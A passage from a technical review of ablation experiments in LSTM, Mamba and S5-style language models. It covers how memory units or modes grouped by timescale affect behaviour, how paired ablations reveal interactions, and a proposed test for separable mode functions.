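Several studies come closer by grouping memories according to how fast they fade. In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent design in which gates control what each unit keeps. They set the timescales of the 1,150 second-layer units by fixing a forget-gate parameter throughout training. After training, they sorted the units by timescale, silenced them in 23 groups of 50, and measured how well the network still predicted words of different frequencies.

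Silencing units with timescales of 20 to 300 steps did the most harm on rare words. Units with timescales of 5 to 10 steps mattered most for words of medium frequency, and the fastest units mattered most for the most common words. This experiment is the best existing template for a test on modes, because different groups damaged different behaviours and all the groups were the same size. But Mahto and colleagues silenced units in groups of 50, and they did not silence two groups together, so their data can't show whether the groups work independently.

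Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured timescales in an LSTM trained by others by giving it the same words after different beginnings and recording how soon each unit's activity became similar again. Among the slow units, they identified 9 "controllers" with strong connections to one another and 10 "integrators" with more typical connections. Compared with silencing random sets of the same size, silencing the controllers made predictions worse overall, while silencing the integrators worsened predictions only for the last words of sentences. The dissociation is in one direction only, because silencing the controllers affected predictions throughout the sentence. A character-level LSTM had no comparable group of integrators.

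In small recurrent networks that had to remember a context cue, slow units mattered more than their activity suggested. In *Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity*, Kurikawa (2025) gave 160 of each network's 200 units a time constant of 1 and the other 40 a time constant of 10. The fast units distinguished the two contexts more strongly (about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the slow units). But in every network, silencing 10 slow units increased the error more than silencing 10 fast ones.

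The comparison is uneven because 10 units are a quarter of the slow group but only a sixteenth of the fast group. If units within each group can substitute for one another, losing 10 would impair the slow group more for that reason alone. The assigned time constants were also a poor guide to behaviour, since they differed by a factor of 10 while the timescales of the units' activity averaged about 38 and 23. The units excite one another, so a fast unit can remain active for a long time. Modes in one diagonal layer can't excite one another, so their eigenvalues are a more reliable guide to how long their activity lasts.

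Two studies tested slow channels in Mamba models. A channel is one of the network's parallel streams, with all the memories attached to it, so each ablation still removes many memories at once. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used 672 facts that every model completed correctly, such as who owns Beats Music. They blocked the flow of information from the words that name the subject to the last word of the prompt, over windows of nine layers.

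Blocking only the slowest third of channels lowered the probability of the right answer about as much as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third did little. This is partly expected, because a fast channel has already lost most of the information about the subject by the time the last word arrives. Endy and colleagues call the analysis correlational. In smaller models, they found no such difference between slow and fast channels when they blocked information from other words, which suggests that the slow channels matter specifically for carrying the subject.

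In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked about one of them. They looked for channels in which more than 70% of the memories kept at least 70% of their content from the start of the list to the end. In the three layers with the most such channels, they set those channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement. Recall of that statement fell sharply, but it stayed largely intact when they did the same to an equal number of random channels.

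The result is good evidence that the model uses slow channels to remember the first statement. Airlangga and colleagues also claim that the intervention spares short-term memory, but its timing largely guarantees this, because setting a decay factor to zero erases what a channel held before that step, and the later statements had not yet arrived. Erasing the same channels just before the question would be a fairer test. If they hold only early material, the model should still recall the last statement.

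*Beyond Semantics* (2025) chose channels by their estimated effect on copying instead of by their decay. Removing the top 5–10% weakened the models' tendency to repeat earlier patterns more than removing random channels did.

### Single units in other networks

In an earlier study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted single units from image classifiers. They found that how selectively a unit responded to one class was a poor guide to how much deleting it hurt the network's performance. Networks that had memorised random labels also depended more on single units than networks that had learned real patterns.

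Some units do have specific functions. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) deleted units one at a time from the LSTM that Chien and colleagues later studied, and tested whether it still matched verbs to their subjects across intervening nouns. Deleting one unit impaired agreement with singular subjects, and deleting another impaired agreement with plural ones. Because each deletion damaged one behaviour and spared the other, a pattern called a double dissociation, the result can't simply mean that one behaviour is more fragile.

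Measuring timescales alone would not have identified these units. Chien and colleagues measured a timescale of only about 3 words for both, ranking them around 129th of 635, although they carry number information over long distances. Averaging over all sentences would also have hidden the difference between them.

A weaker form of the pattern recurred across training runs. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports an agreement test on 20 Italian language models with 1,300 units each. Deleting the most important unit in each model sharply lowered accuracy on sentences where an intervening noun conflicted with the noun that the verb or adjective had to match. Deleting the three most important units left average accuracy at 52–56%, close to guessing. Agreement on these sentences therefore depended mostly on a few units in each network,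 though not always on just one.

Finding a set of heads that a behaviour needs does not show that it is the only such set. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) looked for heads in Mamba-2 that respond strongly to the marker that opens a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, silencing these heads raised the loss on predicting line breaks by 6.79 nats more than silencing random sets of the same size. (A rise of one nat means that the probability of the right answer falls by a factor of about 2.7.) A second selection rule chose 254 heads, only 13 of which were in the first set, and silencing all 254 raised the loss by 7.34 nats. Without the shared heads, silencing the first set still raised the loss by 6.58 nats, and silencing the second raised it by 1.68.

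A lack of effect is equally hard to interpret. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a variable from a network's activations. Deleting the direction a probe used did not remove the information, because a new probe could read it from the remaining directions. In a small Mamba model that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 afterwards.

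Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly until no probe could read the variable or the process reached a limit. In a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters, deleting up to 256 directions this way removed 89% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting random directions removed about 1%. Deleting a single direction had almost no effect. These directions were in the signal passed between blocks, not in the recurrent state, but the same could happen with modes. If several modes store the same cue, deleting one may change nothing even though the network needs the cue.

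### Measuring how two modes interact

Paired ablations can reveal some of this redundancy. Let Δᵢ be the damage from removing mode i, Δⱼ the damage from removing mode j, and Δᵢⱼ the damage from removing both. Their interaction is

Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ

If damage means the energy of the layer's output error, the interaction equals the cross term from the theory of diagonal layers. For the cancelling pair with eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.89, it is 0.02 − 5.26 − 4.81 = −10.05. This is large and negative because removing the second mode undoes the damage from removing the first.

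One can apply the same formula to behaviour. In the next table, 1 means that the behaviour fails completely and 0 that it survives.

| Arrangement | Without i | Without j | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs, test of the first job | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate jobs, test of the second job | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate jobs, test that needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One joint response, such as a delay | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
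| Either mode is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Ablation cannot distinguish two modes with separate functions from two modes that produce a response jointly if the only test requires both functions. A single accuracy score for a whole task, as in the Long Range Arena, can have this problem. Testing each behaviour separately avoids it.

The measured interaction between two modes can also depend on the scale. Suppose the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, removing either mode lowers it to 0.4, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. The two single removals do 0.4 of damage each and the joint removal does 0.6, so the interaction is −0.2. It is zero if damage is measured in log-probability instead. Log-probability is usually the better choice because it does not level off near zero, but researchers should choose a scale before they see the results.

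Jiang and Zhang's data show a real interaction between two sets of heads. One set responds to the start of a text, and the other responds to both the start of a text and line breaks. On line breaks, silencing both sets together did 9.36 nats of damage, while their separate effects added up to 6.63, so the interaction was +2.73. On the first words of a text, the joint damage was smaller than the sum. The same components can therefore compensate for each other's loss in one behaviour and have overlapping effects in another.

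Ablating modes in pairs can still miss redundancy. If three modes store identical copies of a cue and any one is enough, removing one or two of them has no effect. Only removing all three reveals that the network needs the cue.

### A test that could establish a separable function

An experiment could combine these ideas in a small S5 or LRU network. The network would see several cues in each sequence and then have to report one after 10 steps or another after 700. The researchers would take the following steps:

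1. Train several networks with different random seeds on both delays.
2. In each network, use one set of sequences to choose a fast and a slow conjugate pair by a rule fixed in advance, such as the pair with the highest output energy within a given range of half-lives.
3. On new sequences, ablate each pair alone and measure the log-probability of the right answer for both delays.
4. Ablate both pairs together and calculate the interaction for each delay.
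5. Repeat the measurements after removing various random sets of other modes.
6. Ablate control modes and directions with the same output energy.

A separable function would produce a double dissociation with interactions near zero, and both results would persist when other modes are missing. The fifth step matters because a function counts as separable only if it depends on the mode regardless of which other modes are present. Without this step, we couldn't rule out that the chosen mode is one of several that work only in combination.

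A mode with |λ| = 0.9 keeps 35% of a cue after 10 steps and practically nothing after 700, while a mode with |λ| = 0.999 keeps 99% after 10 steps and 50% after 700. The slow mode could therefore support recall at both delays, so the more informative result of ablating it is whether short-delay recall survives. The fast mode can't hold a cue for 700 steps, but ablating it could still impair long-delay recall if it helps to encode the cue before a later layer stores it.

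Even a clean result would show only that the network divides its modes by timescale. To test whether single modes differ in what they remember, the researchers would need two modes with similar half-lives and two kinds of cue with the same delay, perhaps a colour and a shape. If removing one mode impairs memory only for colours and removing the other impairs it only for shapes, timescale can't explain the difference.

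Controls of equal energy are essential, because removing any large contribution may disrupt later layers. Jiang compared each probe direction with random directions whose variance was within 20% of its own, and removing these controls reduced the accuracy above chance by at most 0.4%. When Jiang and Zhang silenced their selected units in Mamba-2 and the original Mamba, retrieval of a planted fact fell from 30 successes in 30 trials to none, while silencing a random set of the same size had no effect. They then silenced other units with similarly large activity. Retrieval still worked in Mamba-2 but collapsed in the original Mamba, so in the original Mamba the first result was not specific to the selected units.

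The best control for ablating a mode is ablating another mode with a similar half-life and the same output energy. Random directions are harder to use as controls, because rescaling a mode's input and output weights reciprocally changes what a "random" direction contains without changing the layer's output. Drawing the directions in balanced coordinates avoids this problem. Researchers can also ablate the balanced directions themselves. If this produced cleaner dissociations than ablating modes, that would suggest that the network's functions depend on combinations of modes. Researchers should do all these ablations at the readout, where removing a mode and removing a direction are the same kind of operation.

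Modes cannot be matched by index across networks trained from different seeds, because the seventeenth mode of one network has no particular relation to the seventeenth mode of another. Repeated experiments can instead compare the modes that the selection rule picks out in each network. If the rule selects a mode with the predicted function in nine networks out of ten, the design and task tend to produce such modes. If it does so in only one, that network may still have a separable mode, but the result is little evidence about other networks.

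### Whether modes are the right thing to ablate

Modes are well suited to ablation because a layer's output is an exact sum of their contributions, and each mode's eigenvalue fixes how long its contribution lasts. The contributions of attention heads also add up exactly within a layer, but heads have no fixed decay rate, and researchers usually have to estimate the timescales of LSTM units. Modes therefore allow sharper predictions about delays and make it easier to find out why a prediction failed.

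Redundancy is the most serious practical difficulty. An S5 layer with 256 modes has 128 conjugate pairs, which give 8,128 combinations of two and 341,376 combinations of three. Testing every combination of two is feasible in a small network, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test. Researchers could start with the groups that have large cross terms, but they could still miss copies in different layers, which have no cross term with each other.

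Another objection is that an eigenvalue describes how long a mode retains information but doesn't identify that information. An S5 mode reads from all the channels through B and writes to all of them through C. Researchers know these weights exactly, but the channels may have no simple meaning, especially after several nonlinear layers. Mode ablation is likely to be most informative in the first layer, where the inputs are closest to the data. In deeper layers, researchers would first have to work out what the channels represent, and once they had, the modes may no longer be the simplest description.
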